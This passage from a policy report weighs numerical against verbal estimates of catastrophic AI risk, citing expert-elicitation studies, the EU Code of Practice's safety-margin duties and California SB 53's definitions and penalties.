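| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | Five years | 21.5% |
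| Williams and colleagues | Epidemic that people cause, over 100,000 deaths | One year | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | One year | 0.15%, or 1.0% with more capable AI |

Comparing two estimates can be misleading just because they cover different periods. A constant chance of 1% a year adds up to about 5% over five years and 63% over a century. When the estimates are for the same event, comparing them can reveal a real disagreement. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Hubinger's figure is more than three times as high for a much shorter period.

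Numbers also let people weigh the costs and benefits of safeguards, which a rating of "very low" does not. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year in the AI scenario at about $100 billion. Safeguards that halved the increase would be worth having at a cost of $10 billion a year, even if the estimate were four times too high. Specific figures also let experts find exactly where they disagree, which Murray and colleagues consider a main reason to publish them despite the uncertainty.

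One objection to giving a number is that it can seem more precise than it is. Readers may remember the 1.0% and forget that the range reached 13%. Publishing only a range or an upper limit, with the inputs, would reduce this problem, though journalists may still shorten what was published.

A more serious objection is that the methods for getting numbers out of experts are weak. In the SaferAI study, one expert's estimate for attackers with AI was three times lower than the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for benchmark tasks of very different difficulty. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) replies that the US nuclear regulator successfully uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

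The comparison only partly answers the objection. Nuclear engineers have test data and decades of operating records for many components, so they use judgement to fill gaps in the data. In the AI risk models, most of the important figures come from judgement. But verbal ratings have the same weakness. A group that cannot defend "0.1%" cannot defend "very low" any better, and errors are harder to find in a verbal rating.

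Companies may also worry that, after an attack, a plaintiff could use a published estimate of 1% to argue that the developer had foreseen the harm and gone ahead. The phrase "very low but not negligible" also acknowledges that harm is possible, but it is easier to defend because it is vague. Keeping a figure private may not help much if a court can order the company to disclose it.

The case for giving a number is strongest when the estimate is a range for a defined event and its inputs are published, as with Righetti's model for one threat. It is weakest for a single percentage chance of "disaster". Anthropic could produce an estimate like Righetti's for its non-novel weapons rating, withholding any inputs that would help an attacker.

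### What the law requires

European rules come closest to requiring an estimate. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

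Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The international safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues recommend for frontier AI defines risk in the same terms. But the Code allows the estimate to be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and its examples include both a one-word score such as "moderate" and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A company can therefore comply without publishing or even calculating a numerical probability.

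The Code is more demanding about safety margins. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin that takes into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if a model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, including weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments;
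- the safeguards, which people might get around, switch off or undermine.

A setting had switched off the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months, which is an example of the last problem. A company would have to consider evidence about its past accuracy, such as the rating that Anthropic later raised. The Code calls for an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size.

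Before releasing a model, a company sends the EU's AI Office a report describing the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would fail. It must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. Its separate safety framework must estimate when its models will reach the next risk level, using estimates that may be time ranges or probability distributions. Samwald and colleagues require companies to justify these forecasts, including the "underlying assumptions and uncertainties", but do not explicitly require this for the estimate of harm. Because the report goes to the AI Office, outsiders may not learn whether companies use numbers.

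California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), puts numbers on the size of a catastrophic harm but not on its likelihood. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but the law doesn't require them to give a probability or state how uncertain they are.

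The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong should not incur this penalty. The exemption does not cover other lawsuits. The prohibition may still slightly favour vague wording, because "low" is harder to prove false than "below 0.1%".

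SB 53 treats marginal risk differently than Anthropic does. It excludes harm from information that people could get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", the type of AI model the law covers, so a developer can't excuse dangerous advice by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

The law prompted a footnote in the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. The company deals with SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. A chemical attack that seriously injured 60 people with a model's expert help could therefore be a catastrophe under California law, yet be too small to count among the harms whose risk Anthropic rates as "very low".
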